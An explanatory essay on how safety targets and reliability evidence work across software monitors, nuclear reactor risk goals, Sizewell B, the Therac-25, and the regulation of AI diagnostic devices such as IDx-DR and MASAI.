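The bound is weak for a single demand. An assessor who is 99 percent sure that a program is perfect can conclude only that its probability of failing on that demand is at most 1 percent. The bound is more useful over a long service life, because the probability of any failure stays at or below 1 percent no matter how many hours the program runs. For a fleet that flies 500 million hours, a program with a constant failure rate would need a rate of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour to meet the same 1 percent limit.

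An assessor has no obvious way to arrive at 99 percent. Rushby suggests imagining all the programs that similar developers might have written for the same problem, and asking what fraction would be perfect. If the only evidence were a track record, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would require 98 perfect programs out of 98, but nobody can observe that a program is perfect. A formal proof gives stronger grounds, but it applies to a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this description may not match reality.

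### A complex channel and a simple monitor

The idea is most useful when a simple system backs up a complex one. Littlewood and Rushby consider two channels, A and B, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Their main example is the Sizewell B reactor, whose complex shutdown software has a much simpler hard-wired backup. Channel A is too complex for anyone to call it perfect, but testers can estimate its probability of failure on demand, p_A. Channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect, and p_B is the probability that it is not.

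The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Then

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

Multiplying the probabilities is valid here, although it was not for Knight and Leveson's programs. If A fails, the demand is probably a hard one, so B is more likely to fail on it too. But whether B contains a fault does not depend on the demand. For known values of p_A and p_B, A's failure and B's imperfection are therefore independent.

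If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 percent chance that B is imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. In aviation, the simple channel is often a monitor that checks the complex one and triggers recovery if it detects a danger. Engineers also propose this arrangement for neural networks. Aviation guidelines suggest that a Level C channel with a Level A monitor can count as a Level A system. If the Level C channel fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the pair reaches 10⁻⁹ only if the monitor has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being imperfect. A monitor can also cause harm by triggering recovery when nothing is wrong, so Littlewood and Rushby analyse unwanted activations separately.

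The assessor does not know p_A or p_B exactly, and that uncertainty can reintroduce dependence. For example, a mistake in the safety analysis could mean that both channels guard against the wrong danger. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a third number, C, the probability that some shared problem undermines both channels. In the worst case, the system always fails when that happens, so almost all of C is added to the product. In the first example, a C of one in 10,000 would raise the bound from 10⁻⁵ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. For the pair to reach about 10⁻⁹, C would have to be about that small too. The assessor would then have to be almost certain that the engineers had understood the dangers correctly, but Rushby says wrong requirements appear to be the main source of failure in safety-critical systems.

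## Nuclear reactors and their computerised shutdown systems

Aviation authorities limit the probability of each type of aircraft failure, whereas the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets objectives for the risk to people living near a nuclear plant. It adopted two in 1986. For an average person within a mile of a reactor, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

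According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the Commission considered 0.1 percent of the background risk low enough that people living near a plant would have no special concern about it. Many industry commenters had preferred 1 percent, and the Commission did not regard every risk above 0.1 percent as significant. Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 expresses the objectives as annual risks of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for prompt death and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for fatal cancer. The background risks are a thousand times higher: each year, about one in 2,000 people dies in an accident and one in 500 dies of cancer.

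### The working targets

Calculating the risk to someone living near a reactor means modelling an accident from the first failure, such as a broken pump, through to the weather and the evacuation, so the NRC uses two intermediate targets for operating reactors. Core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt, should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (10⁻⁴ per year of one reactor's operation). A large early release should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years (10⁻⁵). This is a release of radioactive material that happens before people nearby have left and is big enough to harm them promptly. A plant exactly at both limits would have a large early release in one of every ten core damage accidents.

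The core damage figure is older than the health objectives. In 1980 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed a goal of 10⁻⁴ for large-scale melting of the fuel, with a separate limit on releases after a melt. The committee wanted both because it doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that melting was much rarer than 10⁻⁴, given sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures. The Commission included 10⁻⁴ in a trial policy in 1983, dropped it from the final version in 1986 and endorsed it again in 1990 as a useful benchmark. The 10⁻⁵ figure followed in 1997. NRC staff used existing risk assessments to find a frequency that would meet the prompt death objective without being needlessly strict.

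An earlier attempt to limit releases failed. The 1986 policy proposed keeping the frequency of a "large release" below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year but did not define the term. The staff looked for a definition until 1993, when they concluded that the limit would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives under any definition.

None of these numbers is a licensing requirement, because the Commission decided in 1990 that risk assessments were too uncertain to be used that way. A plant gets its licence by complying with the regulations, and the goals help the NRC judge whether the regulations are strict enough. The goals cover only harm to health. NRC staff pointed out in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how serious land contamination could be. After the Fukushima accident, they offered the Commission a separate policy on property damage as an option, but it chose only to update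 its cost-benefit guidance. An accident that made a district uninhabitable but exposed few people to radiation would therefore add little to the risk that the goals limit.

### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations, with final rules due within 18 months. The overhaul appears to have left the 1986 goals in place, since none of the rules listed in the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* as of March 2026 is devoted to them. One listed rule would rescind functions of the advisory committee that drafted the first goals.

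The larger change is that licensing can now depend more on calculated risks. In March 2026 the NRC issued Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for new reactors. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), applicants who use it propose their own risk measures and objectives, and risk assessment becomes central to classifying equipment and planning for emergencies. Accidents that a plant must be designed to withstand still have a fixed limit. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that a person at the edge of the site may receive a radiation dose of at most 25 rem in two hours.

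The role of the health objectives in these rules was contentious. In *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation*, written for the Breakthrough Institute, a research group, Stein (2022) argued that the objectives were not a viable measure. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that, according to NRC officials, the final rule changed a proposal on health objectives. In August 2026 the NRC asked for comments on a draft guide to choosing the new measures, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026).

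Plants under the older rules may also come to rely more on estimates of core damage frequency and large early release frequency. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting their owners use these estimates to show that a modification needs no prior approval. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that this route would be optional and that the agency hoped to have a final rule ready for the Commission's review around the end of the year. A wrong estimate would then matter more, since it could determine whether the NRC reviewed a change before the owner made it.

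### Multiplying along an accident sequence

The estimates come from probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the events that could start an accident. For each one, they draw an event tree, which branches according to whether each safeguard works. They then multiply the frequency of the starting event by the failure probabilities along a branch to get the frequency of that sequence of events.

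The table shows one branch, using simple, invented numbers. A plant loses its outside power supply once in 20 years. It has two emergency diesel generators, and if both fail, a steam-driven pump can still cool the core. The containment is the strong building around the reactor.

| Event | Probability | Frequency per reactor-year so far |
|---|---|---|
| Outside power is lost | | 5 × 10⁻² |
| First generator fails | 0.02 | 10⁻³ |
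| Second generator fails | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Steam-driven pump fails, and the core is damaged | 0.05 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Containment fails early | 0.1 | 10⁻⁷ |

This sequence would use up only 1 percent of the allowance for core damage. A full assessment adds up many such sequences.

Now suppose that one power loss in 100 comes from a flood that also disables both generators and the pump. Core damage from that cause alone has a frequency of

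0.05 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year

which is 500 times the result in the table and five times the target. Even if the flood caused only one power loss in 10,000, core damage from it would be five times as frequent as the table suggests. Something similar happened at Fukushima in 2011. An earthquake cut off the outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the emergency generators.

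Analysts can include floods and other shared causes in the tree only if they think of them, and they often have little data for estimating the probability of each one. The advisory committee told the NRC in 1987 that risk assessment had a "fundamental inability" to calculate precise values, because data vary, analysts understand some physical processes poorly and no list of accidents is complete. The Commission later agreed that how well a plant is run is vital to its safety but can't be quantified like the other objectives.

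The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group that has criticised the NRC, gives an example of how unstable the results of risk assessments can be. The Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants in Tennessee have the same design and the same owner. The original calculations put the likelihood of an accident at Watts Bar at about 13 times that at Sequoyah, and recalculation reduced the ratio to two. The group also points to a backup shutdown system at plants built by General Electric, which has been much less reliable in practice than estimated in risk assessments.

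### The accident record

Three accidents at commercial power stations have destroyed much of a reactor core: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three cores melted. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the rate is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ accidents per reactor-year.

If the true frequency had been 10⁻⁴ throughout, the expected number of accidents would have been two, and the chance of three or more would have been about 32 percent. Three accidents are therefore compatible with the NRC's target, but hardly compatible with an average of 10⁻⁵, at which the chance of three or more would have been about one in 1,000. The 95 percent confidence interval for the frequency is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁴.

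The result depends on which events are counted. Five damaged cores give a rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, and including smaller fuel melts, such as the one at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would raise it. If the true rate were 10⁻⁴, the chance of five or more damaged cores would have been only about 5 percent. But that calculation treats the five as independent, and a single tsunami led to three of them. The target applies to each reactor separately, so it does not account for the chance that one event will damage several reactors on the same site.

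The main disagreement is about whether the worldwide average applies to any particular plant. Chernobyl had a Soviet design without the kind of containment building that Western plants have, so its accident is poor evidence about an American reactor. Operators and regulators also made changes after each of the three accidents, so a modified plant may be safer than the ones in the record.

This argument could be used to exclude any accident from the count, because investigators can nearly always find a feature that other plants lack or a weakness that owners have since corrected. Leaving out every such case would reduce the count to zero without showing that an accident from another unforeseen cause is any less likely. It is fairer to choose the group of plants before looking at their accidents. American reactors, to which the NRC's target applies, have had one of the three accidents in roughly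 5,000 reactor-years. At the target rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, there was about a 39 percent chance of at least one accident, so the American record doesn't refute the target either, though it is far too short to confirm it.

The record provides even less evidence about large early releases. If they occurred at the target rate of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the probability of at least one in 20,000 reactor-years would be about 18 percent, so Chernobyl alone does not show that the target is wrong. According to the NRC, calculated risks for new reactor designs are at least ten times lower than for existing plants. Confirming a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year by the rule of three would require 400 reactors of such a design to run for 750 years without an accident.

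### Sizewell B

When an event tree includes a reactor's shutdown software as a safeguard, analysts need a failure probability for the software too. The best-known British case is Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the English coast. Its protection system shuts the reactor down when it detects dangerous conditions.

The plant has two such systems. In 1989 the minister Michael Spicer told Parliament that a computer-based primary system would protect against all faults, and a system without computers would protect against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). A rough calculation shows why the backup matters most for the more frequent faults. Suppose the software fails on one demand in 1,000. If a fault that needs a shutdown happens once a year, software alone would leave the reactor unprotected once in 1,000 years, ten times more often than the NRC's target for core damage. If the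 fault happens once in 1,000 years, the same software would leave the reactor unprotected only once in a million years.

Each system has four redundant channels and acts when two of them signal it to. This protects against broken sensors and failed circuits, and prevents one faulty channel from shutting down the plant unnecessarily. It does not protect against a programming mistake that all four computers share, which is partly why there is a second system.

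The Independent reported that a task force of the British Computer Society had sent an open letter to the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then the British regulator, arguing that the software was too long and complex to be completely reliable. The government answered, in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, that the inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation until the plant's owner, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. A safety case is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

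Nuclear Electric had to assemble much of that evidence after the supplier, Westinghouse, had written the program. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) covers static analysis, in which analysts examine a program without running it. Engineers also estimated the software's reliability from tests. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) cites this as an early example of quantifying software reliability. Static analysis can reveal faults that tests would rarely trigger, and testing can provide a failure probability. Littlewood gives a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand for the software.

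### The limit on software claims

That figure is ten times weaker than the strongest claim British nuclear assessors customarily accept for a single computer-based system, which is about one failure in 10,000 demands (10⁻⁴). The limit applies however carefully the developers worked, so an assessor can reject a safety case that needs a better figure without finding a fault in the program.

The limit is close to what testing can support. Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand with 99 percent confidence takes about 46,000 representative demands without a failure. This figure comes from the rule of three, with 4.6 instead of 3 divided by the claimed failure probability. A claim of 10⁻⁵ would take about 460,000 demands.

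Computers can now run that many tests for some programs. Ashmore tested a control algorithm already in service at 320 cases a second on a single processor core. At that speed, 46,000 tests would take less than two and a half minutes, and the 4.61 million needed for 10⁻⁶ would take four hours. Reactor protection software is harder to test because a realistic demand is a sequence of changing temperatures, pressures and other readings rather than a single input. Real emergencies are so rare that testers must rely largely on models to decide how often each kind should appear in the tests, and faster computers do not correct errors in that choice.

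A British study group reached a similar conclusion in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), which the government's nuclear safety advisers endorsed. The group described the reliability that anyone can demonstrate for software as "quite modest" and advised designers not to rely on more. It believed that computers could make plants safer and had worked well in critical roles. But it thought that even fairly small programs must be assumed to contain design faults, and that the operating record was far too short to show otherwise.

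Littlewood and colleagues call claims of extremely high reliability "not believable" when they rest on combining two programs and multiplying their failure probabilities to get around the limit, because of the problem found in Knight and Leveson's experiment. British assessors also watch for several modest claims for low-grade computer systems that add up to an implausibly large one. The modest claims are easy to miss because analysts may already have included them in the frequency of the starting event.

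The issue came up again with the UK EPR, a French-designed reactor. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates British plants, required the designers to justify revised reliability figures for the protection systems, both separately and in combination. It also wanted them to settle the scope of independent checks that included statistical testing and static analysis. One research report for the ONR concluded that no single method can accurately estimate software reliability on its own.

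An analyst who leaves software out of the calculation because its reliability is uncertain can misjudge the rest of the system. In Ashmore's example, a system fails if part C fails, or if both a program A and its mechanical backup B fail. C fails with probability 10⁻⁵ and B with probability 10⁻². Some analysts give the program an absurdly low failure probability, such as 10⁻³¹, to remove it from the calculation. C then appears to be the main weakness, and engineers will try to improve it. If the program's real failure probability is 10⁻², the chance of losing both A and B is 10⁻⁴, ten times the chance of losing C, and the work on C is largely wasted. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would be enough for the engineers to choose the right part.

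### Machine learning in nuclear plants

In September 2024 the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper setting out principles on artificial intelligence for developers, plant owners and regulators. It contains neither requirements nor guidance, and any future rules, if needed, would go through each agency's usual process (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). One of its main topics, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*, is how to manage a system based on the consequences of its failure and how autonomous it is. A program that sorts maintenance records would need much less evidence than one that could prevent a reactor from shutting down.

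The regulators want developers to use existing safety and security engineering principles, according to a briefing by the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS, 2024). They also want operators to have "the right balance of trust" in AI systems, NucNet reported. An operator who trusts a system too much is less likely to catch its mistakes, and one who trusts it too little may ignore a correct warning.

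The regulators quoted in World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* mention as a benefit that AI "could also be dynamically retrained" to learn from new experience. This conflicts with the way British assessors have judged software. A retrained neural network is a different program, so on Littlewood's conservative rule its count of successful tests returns to zero. If its owner claimed a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand and retrained it every month, testers would have to run 46,000 new tests each month.

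A network that stays fixed after training avoids this problem, and testers could run as many demands on it as on any other program. It would still be harder to assess than the Sizewell B software. Its behaviour depends on numbers learned from data, so analysts cannot check its steps against written requirements as they can for an ordinary program. A safety case would therefore depend more on the tests, and on how well the simulated emergencies matched real ones.

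The regulators have not yet turned the 2024 principles into numerical targets for machine learning. In April 2026 the NRC still featured the joint paper on its page about outside work on AI, and no rule on its list for the overhaul was specifically about AI. In Britain, a neural network in a protection system would presumably fall under the customary limit of 10⁻⁴ for computer-based systems.

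## Medical devices and the weighing of benefit against risk

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold from late 1982. It treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and could convert the beam to X-rays to reach deeper ones. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current, because a filter that evened out the beam also absorbed most of it. A rotating turntable moved the filter and other equipment into place. If the machine fired at full current with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would receive an enormous overdose.

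Electrical and mechanical interlocks prevented this on older machines. Leveson and Turner explain in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) that AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the turntable. One programmer had developed the software over several years, starting from the program for an earlier model.

In March 1983 AECL analysed the safety of its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. The analysis assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to it selecting the wrong mode. It gave no justification for either number. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died.

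The two probabilities apparently covered only hardware. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they excluded any that remained. In their model, the computer made mistakes only when a part broke or when something like electrical noise corrupted its memory. The estimate of 10⁻¹¹ may have been reasonable for those causes. The analysts also noted that software does not wear out, which is true but rules out only random failures. At least some of the overdoses were systematic failures, caused by programming faults that appeared when an operator acted within a very short interval.

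AECL's testing could not have supported such a low figure for the software. Its quality assurance manager told users that the software had been used for 2,700 hours. By the rule of three, that many hours without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below about 1.1 × 10⁻³ per hour. If AECL meant its 10⁻¹¹ as an hourly rate, it was about 100 million times lower than that bound.

The actual rate can be roughly estimated because only eleven machines were in use. If all of them had run for 2,000 hours a year for four years, the total would have been 88,000 hours, and six overdoses would be about 7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The true rate was probably higher, since some machines started later. After the accidents, AECL repeated the analysis with a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for every kind of software failure, which is close to the estimate from the accidents. Leveson and Turner doubted that one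 number could apply to them all, and compared this to assigning the same rate to everything that can go wrong with a car.

AECL also misjudged the effect of a repair. In July 1985 a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped and indicated that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as was normal, and the same thing happened several more times. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. The company's engineers could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch on the turntable. They redesigned the switch mechanism and claimed that the machine was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". In December a machine in Yakima, Washington, with the redesigned switch mechanism overdosed another patient. Leveson and Turner concluded that a software error had probably caused the Hamilton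 accident too. Even if the claimed improvement was correct for the switch, it therefore had little to do with the actual danger.

The previous model, the Therac-20, contained one of the same software faults but injured nobody, because it still had its interlocks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) eventually approved a plan that added independent hardware protection to the Therac-25. One of its officials wrote that the agency could not be certain every software fault had been found, but was confident the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences. That judgment did not depend on a failure rate for the software.

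### Regulation without a general limit

Medical device regulators have no general counterpart to aviation's 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or the nuclear target of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, partly because devices range from thermometers to heart valves, and partly because keeping a device off the market can also harm people. If an airline grounds an unsafe aircraft, its passengers travel another way, but a patient who can't have a risky implant may die of the disease it treats. A regulator therefore has to compare how patients would fare with the device and without it.

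Manufacturers usually make this comparison using ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The standard sets no limit on acceptable risk, so each manufacturer sets its own criteria and then estimates, for each hazard, how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. If an infusion pump delivers too much of a drug in one treatment in 10,000, and one such overdose in 100 causes serious injury, the probability of serious injury is one in a million per treatment.

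If a risk exceeds the manufacturer's criteria, the manufacturer has to reduce it. The standard puts safer design first, then protective measures such as alarms and interlocks, and finally warnings and training. If the remaining risk is still too high and no further reduction is practicable, the manufacturer may argue that the medical benefit outweighs it. The manufacturer also has to judge all the remaining risks together and keep collecting information after the device is on sale. Because manufacturers set their own criteria, two companies could apply different limits to the same hazard, although a regulator may reject criteria that it considers too lax.

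US law requires a "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. For safety, valid scientific evidence must show that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks when people use the device as intended. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class I devices mostly need to meet only general rules, class II devices also have special requirements for their type, and class III devices, which carry the highest risks, normally need full approval based on clinical evidence.

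The European Union's 2017 regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. A European manufacturer must therefore keep reducing risks even after they meet its own criteria for acceptability. For example, if a better interlock would make a drug pump's already acceptable overdose risk ten times smaller without making the pump less useful, the manufacturer should add it.

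### Assuming that software will fail

Software is difficult to fit into this process because manufacturers can rarely justify a probability for a programming fault. IEC 62304, the main international standard for developing medical software, addressed this in 2006 by requiring manufacturers to assume a 100 percent probability of malfunction for any software whose malfunction could cause a hazard. According to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, the aim was to stop manufacturers from arguing that defects were improbable. Manufacturers could no longer exclude programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them, as AECL had done.

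The assumption determined how carefully the manufacturer had to develop the software. Class C covered software that could contribute to death or serious injury, class B covered software that could cause only lesser injuries, and class A covered software that could not injure anyone. A higher class required more work and more evidence, as with the assurance levels for aircraft software.

Georg Heidenreich, who followed the discussions in the working group, said that the assumption of a 100 percent chance of software failure applied only to classification and not to decisions about whether a risk was acceptable. It would be absurd as a prediction, since a device whose software always failed would be useless, and it would make the estimated risk of many software products unacceptably high. Aircraft designers make a similar assumption about single parts.

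An amendment in 2015 kept the assumption but allowed safeguards outside the software to lower its class further. IEC's *Medical device software* describes the change as adding a risk-based approach to classification. Previously, a hardware safeguard could lower the software by one class, from C to B or from B to A. LDRA's *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing* explains that under the amendment, software starts in class C by default, and the manufacturer works through a decision tree that includes outside safeguards. If those safeguards keep the risk acceptable, the software can go directly into class A.

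Suppose a program controls a heating pad, and a separate thermal switch cuts the power if the pad gets too hot. If the switch fails once in 10,000 times, the manufacturer may count the chance of overheating from a software failure as 1 × 10⁻⁴. The 1 is the assumed probability that the software fails, and it stays the same however well the programmers worked. Under this rule, the Therac-20's interlocks might have justified a lower class for its software, but the Therac-25's software would have had to stay in class C.

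### A test that misses one case in eight

IDx-DR was the first AI system the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness but is treatable if doctors find it early. Staff in an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. If the pictures are too poor, it gives no result.

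In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy on people with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of the disease. Their affiliations include IDx, the company that made the system. They locked the software against changes before the trial started. The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, including some chosen for their high blood sugar so that more participants would have the disease. The staff who took the pictures for the software had no experience of photographing eyes and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the software's results. The researchers could compare the software's results with the experts' grades for 819 patients.

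| Experts' grading | Software detected disease | Software did not detect disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| No or mild retinopathy | 65 | 556 | 621 |

The system detected 173 of the 198 patients with the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4 percent. It correctly cleared 89.5 percent of the other patients, a measure called specificity. After correcting for the extra patients with high blood sugar, the researchers estimated a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent.

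The trial had numerical targets, but they applied only to this device. IDx had discussed with the FDA in advance the targets of at least 85 percent sensitivity and 82.5 percent specificity. The results exceeded both, although the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true value could be below the target. If the software had been wrong about every patient whom the experts couldn't grade, sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent.

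A test that misses one case in eight would not reach even SIL 1, the lowest level for industrial safety systems, which allows at most one dangerous failure in ten demands. The FDA accepted the test largely because fewer than half of patients with diabetes have the eye examinations that doctors recommend. Abràmoff and colleagues report that years of effort had not increased that share.

In a group of 1,000 patients with about the same disease rate as in the trial, 240 have the disease. If half of the patients see a specialist and the specialists miss nothing, they find 120 cases. If all 1,000 take the IDx-DR test during a routine visit, the software detects about 210 cases and misses about 30. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, however, ophthalmologists examining eyes directly found between 33 and 73 percent of cases, measured against the same grading scale.

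This comparison depends on what patients do after the test. If IDx-DR replaced the usual examinations and only half of the patients with detected disease followed up the referral, about 105 would reach a specialist, fewer than the original 120. Patients who have just heard that something is wrong are presumably more likely to make an appointment than those who have only received a reminder, but the trial did not measure this.

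The FDA's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *IDx-DR*, gives two main reasons why missed cases were tolerable. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later test can still find it. Patients should also keep seeing an eye specialist as usual, and the specialist would find some of the missed cases. The second reason is weaker, because the test is useful mainly for patients who don't see a specialist regularly. A negative result might even persuade some patients that they no longer need to see one.

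The first reason is stronger because the disease becomes easier to detect as it gets worse, which makes a repeat test useful. In the main trial, the software detected every patient with retinopathy above a certain severity on the standard scale, including all 16 with the most advanced form. But a repeat test on an unchanged eye will usually repeat the mistake. In a separate study, 24 patients each took the test ten times, and 23 of them got the same result every time the software gave one. The chance that two such tests both miss a case is therefore higher than the one in 64 expected if errors were independent.

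False alarms were less of a concern to the FDA. More than a quarter of the patients whom the software flagged did not have the disease, but they would only be sent for an examination that doctors recommend every year anyway. If a false alarm had led to surgery, for example, the same error rate could have been unacceptable.

The trial also shows how much an error rate can depend on conditions. An almost identical system missed 3 percent of cases in an earlier laboratory study, compared with 13 percent in doctors' offices in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to less experienced photographers and partly to a stricter comparison, since the experts' images covered more than twice as much of the retina. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* found that sensitivity and specificity in routine use fell when the analysis included patients with missing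 or unusable images.

### The MASAI mammography trial

IDx-DR's trial measured how well the software agreed with experts. A randomised trial can show whether care with the software is better than care without it. The largest such trial of AI in breast screening is MASAI, which Swedish researchers ran within a public screening programme. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

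The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Every mammogram therefore had at least one human reader, and a mistakenly low score reduced the number of readers from two to one.

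The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one due. Some of these grew after the screening, and radiologists missed the others during it. The cancer detection rates below are from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the sensitivity and specificity are from epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading*.

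| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The reading workload fell by 44 percent. The 12 percent drop in interval cancers could be due to chance, since there were about 82 cases in one group and 93 in the other. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, and it did: AI-supported reading was not worse than the usual method by more than a margin set in advance.

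The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it needs care. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5 percent

If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, finding 6.4 cancers at screening would still have raised sensitivity to about 78 percent. Roughly two thirds of the gain therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from fewer interval cancers. Some cancers found at screening would never have harmed the patient, and finding more of those would raise sensitivity without helping anyone. Two results make this less likely to be the whole explanation. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them was useful. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) also reports 27 percent fewer interval cancers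 of the more aggressive invasive types.

By this measure, screening with AI missed about one cancer in five, compared with about one in four under existing practice, and it required less work from radiologists. An absolute target such as 10⁻³ misses per cancer would have ruled out both methods and left women with no screening.

### Approving changes in advance

The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, and the software has since changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 percent for version 1.7. Both versions gave it to about 45 percent of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, the new version would therefore send a different set of women to a second radiologist, and nobody has repeated the trial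 to see how this affects their health.

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Frequently updated models would therefore need repeated applications. In an early attempt to manage this problem, IDx-DR's authorisation required the company to write a protocol specifying how large a change to the device would need a new submission.

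A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review planned changes to a device together with the original device. It describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, provided it follows the agreed methods. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for such plans in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in 2024.

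A plan for an eye test, for example, might allow the manufacturer to retrain the software for a new camera if the software's sensitivity stays above 85 percent on a specified set of images. A change that made the software diagnose a different disease would probably need a new regulatory application.

Such plans are practical partly because the error rates are high enough to measure. The IDx-DR trial estimated sensitivity to within about five percentage points with 198 diseased patients. Estimating it to within two points would take about 1,100 diseased patients, or roughly 4,500 patients in total if a quarter have the disease. A manufacturer could collect images from that many patients and test every new version on them. Supporting the customary 10⁻⁴ claim for reactor software takes about ten times as many tests.

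If a manufacturer tests many versions on the same images and releases the one with the best score, that score will be partly due to luck. Over time, developers may also adapt the software to the peculiarities of those images. A plan therefore needs new test data from time to time, especially if cameras or patients change.

### Similar devices, thin evidence and recalls

Most AI-enabled devices on the American market got there without a trial like IDx-DR's, through a route known as 510(k). The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A later version of IDx-DR also took this route. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared it in June 2021 without new clinical data, based on software checks and a test of whether untrained staff could use the updated interface.

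Critics object that small differences can accumulate along a chain of similar devices. Suppose regulators accept a new device as equivalent if its sensitivity is at most two percentage points lower than the last one's. After five such steps, sensitivity could have fallen from 87 percent to 77 percent, even though each device met the limit. The Therac-25 also shows the danger of relying on similarity to earlier devices. Its program reused parts of the software from earlier machines, but those machines had interlocks that made software errors less dangerous.

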